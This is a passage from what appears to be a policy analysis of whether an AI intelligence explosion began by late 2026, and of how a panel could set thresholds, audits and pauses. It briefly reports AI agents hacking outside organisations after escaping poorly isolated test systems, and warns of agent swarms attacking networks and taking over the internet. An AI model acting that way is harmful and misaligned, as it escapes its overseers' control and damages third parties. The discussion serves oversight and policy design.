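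Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. That seems right, because compute was still growing while the pace doubled, and no company has held its number of chips fixed as a test.

Forecasters who expect an explosion soon also think it has yet to start. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather have a staff of only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They calculate that the 1.7× speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that several of them published in 2025. Cotra writes that superintelligence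 would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which acceleration compounds, but one doubling is not enough to show that acceleration does compound.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark gains carry over to actual research. In November, Naam compared popular forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in the companies' own work. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, while the estimates in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Naam considers AI's real abilities impressive but far below what such forecasts assume, including the prediction that in 2027 AI will complete tasks that take humans several years.

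Naam also found that the gap was widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either the benchmark extrapolation or *AI 2027* predicted. This weakens the benchmark evidence more than the size of the gap does, because benchmark horizons that were always 33 times too long would still show the right growth rate. A growing gap would mean that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, and that progress on other tasks may be much slower than the doubled pace METR measured on well-specified ones.

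Four months is a short period, though, and researchers choose what to give their agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them messier problems, which would hold down the success rate. Naam's data also concern how long AI can work alone, and an agent that needs correcting every few hours can still let a researcher finish twice as much in a week. The evidence is therefore strong against the claim that AI had already replaced researchers, but much weaker against the claim that research was moving twice as fast.

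### Musk, Altman and the singularity

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes the opposite view. The article uses "singularity" to mean a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control how technology develops. In a post on X, Musk cited as evidence recent events in which AI systems hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. Live Science also attributes the claim to Altman but gives no evidence from him.

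The hacks are evidence that AI agents can be dangerous and hard to contain, but not of how fast AI is improving. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames the developers for failing to isolate their test systems properly, something banks' regulators and hospitals have managed for years. He does accept that AI is slowly becoming the main source of improvements in AI, which is closer to an intelligence explosion than anything on Musk's list.

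Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the claim "laughable". He points to ten tasks he devised with the researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Under this test, AI should match the best human experts on all ten before it counts as generally intelligent. That is a reasonable test of general intelligence, but AI research could accelerate enormously even if AI could not write a good screenplay. Some of the sceptical evidence is also out of date. Live Science cites a best score of 30.2% on the ARC-AGI reasoning test in July, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the test's third version.

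Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes a better objection. From any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we live at a turning point is no evidence that we do. Seth thinks people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight. His argument gives reason to discount Musk's impression that everything is happening at once, but not METR's estimate. METR found that the growth rate had changed, whereas a steady exponential has a constant growth rate.

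Some writers already treat the explosion as a fact. An essay on the blog Noahpinion assumes that "we entered the intelligence explosion" and then remarks that not much in the world has changed. These claims can both be true if "intelligence explosion" refers to what AI can do, but the essay gives a panel no evidence about the pace.

### What the mathematical results show

AI's results in mathematics and computer science are strong evidence of its capability. According to Todd, AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics decades before the median AI researcher had expected. Because the problem was open, the model could not have simply remembered the answer. But a result that arrives earlier than forecast does not show that progress is accelerating, since the forecast may have been wrong from the start.

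A burst of solutions can also come from steady progress. If 100 open problems all had difficulties within ten points of one another on a scale like the ECI, a model line that improved steadily by 15 points a year would go from solving almost none of them to almost all of them in eight months. At 29 points a year, it would take about four months. To tell steady progress from acceleration, a panel would need to know how difficult the problems were before anyone solved them, and nobody knows that about open problems.

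The number of solutions also depends on effort. Once AI began to succeed, people had good reason to try it on more problems and spend more computing power on each. Progress in mathematics, where computers can often check a proof, may also be faster than progress in choosing research directions.

A new theorem is part of the feedback loop only if it helps someone build better AI. Crowcroft gives a less famous but more relevant example. He says that OpenAI and Mark Handley of University College London recently used AI agents to rewrite the networking software of OpenAI's data centres. If this made training runs faster or more reliable, AI directly made its successor easier to build. This is still only one case, and Crowcroft compares it to older software tools that programmers have long used to make better tools.

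### The definitions applied

An intelligence explosion had not begun by early December 2026 under the usual definition, which is years of advances compressed into months or less. The answer differs under the other definitions.

| Definition of the start | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to AI research | Met | Researchers used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 |
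| Anthropic's policy threshold: it observes or expects a doubled pace, plausibly due in large part to AI | Met, by Anthropic's own determination | The declaration of 10 November |
| One company's progress at twice its earlier pace | Impossible to judge from public data | METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2, but 1.3 is plausible and most of the best evidence is secret |
| One company's progress at twice the pace it would have without AI | Impossible to judge from public data | METR's figures imply about 1.7, with 1.2 to 2.1 plausible |
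| The whole industry at twice its pace since 2024 | Not met | METR gets 1.4 with all developers included, and time horizons are doubling no faster than before |
| Years of progress in months, or about ten times the earlier pace | Not met | Even the high end of METR's range is about 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | Not met | Anthropic rated none of its research tasks fully autonomous in August, and METR found that AI could not yet do the most important work alone |
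| Self-sustaining acceleration | Impossible to judge from public data | Chan and colleagues thought not in September, but compute has kept growing and the later evidence is mostly secret |
| Growth faster than exponential | Impossible to judge from public data | One change of slope does not show that doublings will keep getting shorter |
| Capability heading for infinity in finite time | Impossible to judge from public data | Ord shows that no limited stretch of data can settle it without strong assumptions |
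| World output growing by 20–30% a year | Not met | Official statistics show no acceleration remotely this large |
| A singularity beyond human prediction or control | Impossible to judge from public data | Musk and Altman have not tied the claim to anything measurable |

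## Why is it hard to set the threshold in advance, and which designs help?

A low threshold may lead a panel to declare a start that hasn't happened, and a high one may make it notice a real start too late, so anyone who sets a threshold in advance has to choose which mistake to risk more. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that limits set too early could handicap beneficial development, while limits set too late are "useless when you actually need them".

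### Who pays for each mistake

If a panel declares the start of an intelligence explosion too early, AI companies and their investors are harmed first. Under MacAskill's plan, they lose a month of frontier development, and the United States loses a month of its lead. People who would have benefited from better AI wait a little longer, and the next declaration becomes harder to believe.

An early pause may also be of little use. Amodei argues that safety researchers would have learned little during the AI pause that some people called for in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more valuable now.

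If a panel declares too late, nearly everyone is harmed, including people in countries with no AI industry. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For example, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

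A panel would probably be too slow to declare that an intelligence explosion had started, because it would hear mostly from people who stood to lose from an early declaration. A company can calculate what a month's pause costs it and complain loudly, but there is no way to work out what an earlier convention would have prevented.

Decision theory gives a simple rule for weighing the two mistakes. Let E be the cost of a needless declaration and D the cost of missing a real start. A panel should declare when the probability of a start is above

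E / (E + D)

The panel should declare a start at a probability of 25% if missing the start would do three times as much harm as declaring it needlessly, and at 10% if it would do nine times as much. Two experts who agree about the evidence can therefore vote differently because they disagree about the harms. Governments could avoid this by fixing the required probability in advance and asking the panel only whether the evidence supports a probability that high.

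### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an intelligence explosion starts, or about one in five over a year. A panel watches one indicator, which catches a real start 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet months. When the indicator gives a signal, the chance that the start is real is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

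The indicator is fairly good, but three-quarters of its signals are false because quiet months are much more common than starts. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each quiet month, the chance of at least one over two quiet years is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

The next table gives the same calculation for rules that combine several indicators of this quality.

| Rule | Real starts caught | Chance that a signal is real | Chance of a false alarm in two quiet years |
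|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 25% | 71% |
| Both of two, independent | 64% | 84% | 6% |
| Both of two, correlated | 72% | 37% | 46% |
| Two of three, independent | 90% | 72% | 16% |
| All of three, independent | 51% | 99% | 0.3% |

Requiring two independent indicators makes a signal much more trustworthy, but the panel then misses more than a third of real starts. How serious this is depends on why it misses them. If the panel has an independent 64% chance each month of detecting a start that has already happened, it takes only about ten days longer on average than it would with one indicator. But waiting won't help if an indicator can't detect that kind of acceleration at all, for instance because AI has already reached the top score on a benchmark.

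Real indicators are rarely independent. In the correlated row, when one indicator gives a false alarm, the other does too half the time, instead of 5% of the time. When one detects a real start, the other does too 90% of the time. The second indicator then adds little, because it often repeats the first one's mistakes. Two programming benchmarks would behave much like this, since a new training method could raise scores on both. A benchmark trend and a company's use of computing power would make a better pair, because a change in test design would affect only the benchmark trend, although buying more chips could still affect both.

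The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are forecasts of a start before 2029, with the same chance each month over the 25 months from their debate. The monthly chance is then about 0.9% for Erdil and 2.7% for Kokotajlo. After a signal from the single indicator, Erdil should put the chance of a real start at about 13% and Kokotajlo at about 31%. After signals from two independent indicators, the figures are about 70% and 88%. If governments had set the required probability at 25%, only Kokotajlo would vote to declare a start in the first case, but both would in the second.

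### What happens once a pause depends on a measurement

These calculations assume that nobody tampers with the indicators. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. If a high benchmark score can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to lower the score without making the model any weaker. But it also has a reason to raise the score, because customers and investors like high scores. A panel might therefore know that companies had distorted a measure but not whether it was too high or too low.

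Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Some also thought that thresholds based on training compute were easy to game, although outsiders can check them fairly easily.

A company can avoid a threshold without lying. On the scale Anthropic uses, work counts as fully autonomous only if no human is involved, so a company could stay below that level by having an employee approve every training run. It could also divide its research among several models, none of which crossed the threshold alone. If the threshold counted only released models, the company could delay releasing its best one. Such a threshold would give companies a further reason to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, besides competitive advantage, which people cited in 12 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews.

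Other parties have the opposite incentive. If a pause covered only the most capable models, a company that had fallen behind would gain from a declaration that an intelligence explosion had started, so it might exaggerate the evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also use a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except one it favours.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how, if one company adopts a lenient threshold, or one that outsiders can't check, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. The paper proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving companies free to set stricter ones. For automated AI research, the procedure would be to measure AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

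This would stop companies from choosing the most flattering test, but it would also give them all the same test to game. The procedure would also need fixed rules for choosing the trend and the break point. With Anthropic's April data, moving the break point by one model more than doubled the measured acceleration, so anyone allowed to choose it after seeing the data could have picked the more convenient figure.

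### Rules and discretion

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1977, when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government may have good reason to abandon its own best plan. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not build dams to protect them. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worthwhile. People expect this and build anyway, so the government would have done better with a rule it could not break.

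MacAskill's pause could fail in the same way. Promising a pause benefits the United States by making rivals less likely to steal its technology or attack. By the time AI reaches the threshold, the United States will already have had much of this benefit, and racing ahead will look more valuable than before. Rivals who foresee this will not trust the promise.

An automatic rule is harder to abandon, but it works poorly when something unexpected happens. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another preferred rules that could change over time, saying that thresholds chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

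Work on central banks offers two compromises. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff showed that a government tempted to allow inflation can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A government tempted to keep racing could similarly appoint panel members who worry more than it does about missing the start of an intelligence explosion. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann analysed central banks that a government can overrule, but only at some loss to itself. A government could likewise have the power to cancel a declared pause if it gave its reasons and held a public vote in its legislature. It could then correct an obvious mistake, but would be embarrassed to cancel a pause merely for being inconvenient.

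### MacAskill's answers to his critics

In his Forethought note, MacAskill expects the objection that the leading country has no reason to pause. He answers that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal model weights, cut off supplies or launch a pre-emptive attack. He also thinks political leaders, already at the top of their own countries, will be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them. He adds that leaders act partly on ideology, and that the United States would be giving up only a small part of an enormous gain.

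The argument about theft and attack is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. It also helps with broken promises, as long as rivals can still carry out their threats when AI reaches the threshold. This is a good reason for MacAskill's requirement that the threshold come before one country becomes too powerful for the others to threaten.

American policy in 2026 gives his argument little support so far. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence, but it falls far short of a promise to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

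Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. That was too strong, because Anthropic has since postponed its main training run. But a company that delays one run gives up far less than a country that halts all frontier development.

Another objection is that a convention helps only if the explosion unfolds at a medium speed. If it takes days or weeks, it could be well advanced before delegates arrive, and if it is slow, ordinary politics can cope. MacAskill's best guess is that it will build up over several months or a few years, and he thinks a takeoff lasting days or weeks is very unlikely. Starting the pause immediately would give some protection against a fast takeoff. He sees no significant downside to holding the convention even if the explosion is slow.

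Chan and colleagues' timing example supports his reply about fast takeoffs. In the example, progress goes from twice to ten times its starting pace in about seven and a half months, which leaves time for a one-month convention if the panel decides quickly. His reply about slow takeoffs is weaker, because a needless convention would make governments less willing to attend the next one.

MacAskill concedes that the plan might fail if the leader is only a few months ahead. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. The best open models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to the American lead, though companies in both countries may have stronger models they haven't released. A one-month pause that China did not join could use up a quarter of a four-month lead.

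The convention's treaties might also have no force, because the United States could soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a requirement that further AI development be done by an international project. He grants that the League of Nations and the United Nations have been fairly weak, but says more specific agreements have worked better, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Both are encouraging, but each took far longer than a month to negotiate, and neither required the strongest country to give up a decisive advantage.

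### Alerts, votes and defaults

A panel can reduce both kinds of mistake by using easily gathered evidence to decide when to investigate and better evidence to decide whether to act. In the worked example, a single indicator would trigger a needless panel meeting about once every 20 months. Suppose the panel then investigates and reaches the right answer nine times out of ten, whether or not a start has happened. When it declares a start, there is about a 75% chance that it is right, up from 25% after the signal alone. The chance of a needless pause in two years without a start falls from 71% to 11%. The panel still catches 72% of real starts, more than if it required two independent indicators. However, METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, so a panel would need much of the data before the alert.

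A rule that two of three indicators must agree does even better in the table, where it catches more starts than a single indicator and gives far fewer false alarms. But the rule works only while all three indicators can change. If one is always above its threshold, the rule is met whenever either of the other two crosses its own. In the worked example, this raises the chance of a false alarm in two quiet years from 16% to 91%. Anterola and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they tried to define a threshold for biological weapons. AI had already reached expert level on one of the relevant tests, so a condition based on that test could no longer help decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

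The panel should revise its indicators on a fixed schedule. It should run the old and new versions side by side for several months, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a new test for a change in the pace of AI progress. Nobody should be able to revise an indicator during an alert, when companies and governments would have the strongest reason to move the threshold.

The rules also have to cover what happens if the panel can't decide. Normally, no declaration follows, so anyone who wants to avoid a pause only has to keep the argument going. Governments could reverse this default. Once two of three indicators agreed, the start would count as declared after two weeks unless two-thirds of the panel voted against it and published their reasons. This rule would work better with a combination of indicators than with a single one, because a single indicator would give frequent false alarms and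 members would get into the habit of overturning declarations.

### Data that companies cannot withhold

None of these designs works if companies can choose what to report. Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to give governments and outside auditors standardised reports on automation, the pace of progress and research spending. Existing reporting laws either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

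Keeping the reports confidential would remove a company's best excuse for redacting them, but fewer people could then catch a false figure. Auditors can partly make up for this by checking random samples. Bodkin and colleagues calculate, for a somewhat different kind of audit, that if 5% of the items are bad, 45 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 25% are bad, nine checks are enough. A company could still hide a few important facts, so auditors should also examine anything that seems suspicious.

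Bodkin and colleagues also have a good way to deal with stalling. If an audit meeting misses its deadline, the work under audit goes on hold, as if it had failed, until the meeting happens. Any restrictions that follow a failed audit stay in force during an appeal. Similarly, if a company's report is missing, a panel could treat the indicator as above its threshold, so the company would gain nothing by sending the data late.

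### Responses that grow by steps

If a company faces no consequences until it crosses a line that triggers a full pause, it has a very strong reason to stay just below that line. Rules that tighten in small steps weaken this incentive, because reporting a slightly false figure avoids only a slightly stricter rule. Small steps also let a panel act on weaker evidence. If an unnecessary meeting is a hundredth as harmful as missing a necessary one, the panel should meet whenever the chance of an intelligence explosion starting is above 1%. In the worked example, that chance is 2% a month before any indicator gives a signal, so the panel should meet every month.

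The next table shows one way to combine these designs. The waiting period is the one Amodei proposes, and the length of the pause is MacAskill's. The other numbers are illustrative.

| What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Companies send confidential reports every month, and the panel meets to read them |
| One of three indicators passes its threshold | Auditors begin an investigation, and nobody may revise the indicators |
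| Two of three pass, and the panel does not overturn the result within two weeks | Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones |
| The panel puts the chance of a start above the level governments have fixed | The one-month pause and the convention begin |

Each response should lapse after a fixed time unless the panel renews it. The lower steps would give the panel a track record before its most consequential decision.

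There is slight evidence that investors can tolerate the smaller steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the company announced its 14-day waiting period and training delay. One morning's share price proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that any slowdown must drive investors away.

If progress speeds up quickly, a panel that has to take steps in order could still be enforcing a waiting period when it should have called a pause. The panel therefore needs the power to skip steps.

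### Acting without a trigger

Governments could also regulate now instead of waiting for a panel to declare a start. A trigger works only if the indicators detect the start, the panel declares it and governments then keep their promises. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time. A rule already in force doesn't depend on the first two steps, though governments can still fail to enforce it.

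A permanent rule is more of a burden before an intelligence explosion starts, however. If the chance of a start is 2% a month, the expected wait is 50 months, so the rule would be in force for about four years on average before the event it was meant for. This is easy to accept for a reporting requirement but much harder for a halt to AI development.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept the higher cost in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that countries stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue without catastrophic risks, while people keep using today's safe applications. Someone who thinks a late declaration could mean human extinction has good reason to prefer this, because D in the earlier formula is then so large that even a small chance of a start justifies acting. Governments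 would still need a threshold, but they would use it to decide when development could resume.

A less drastic option is to limit the pace of frontier development, which is one of five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. The others are his waiting period, compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a clearly less cautious competitor. Like Anthropic's conditional promises to delay, such a limit might therefore fail in the race it was meant to slow. A legal limit would avoid this problem among companies in one country, but not between countries.

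Bodkin and colleagues would limit automated research to what people understand. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, releases that depended on the work would stop until they could. This rule could slow a company whose AI systems were producing research faster than anyone could follow, whether or not an intelligence explosion had begun. But some safe work would also fail the audit because nobody on the staff had bothered to understand it.

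*The Closing Window* (2026) takes a middle course, in which major governments keep the ability to restrict further frontier AI development if they come to believe it is unacceptably risky, without having to decide now. The regime it describes bans training runs above a set amount of computing power. To make the ban enforceable, countries would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips.

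Much of this would take years to build, as would the legal safeguards against abuse of power that Chan and colleagues recommend. Governments therefore have to begin without waiting for a panel to declare a start, even if they leave the decision to pause until later. The task also gets harder with time. *The Closing Window* warns that once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, controlling training will no longer be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people run those systems, even on small clusters of chips.
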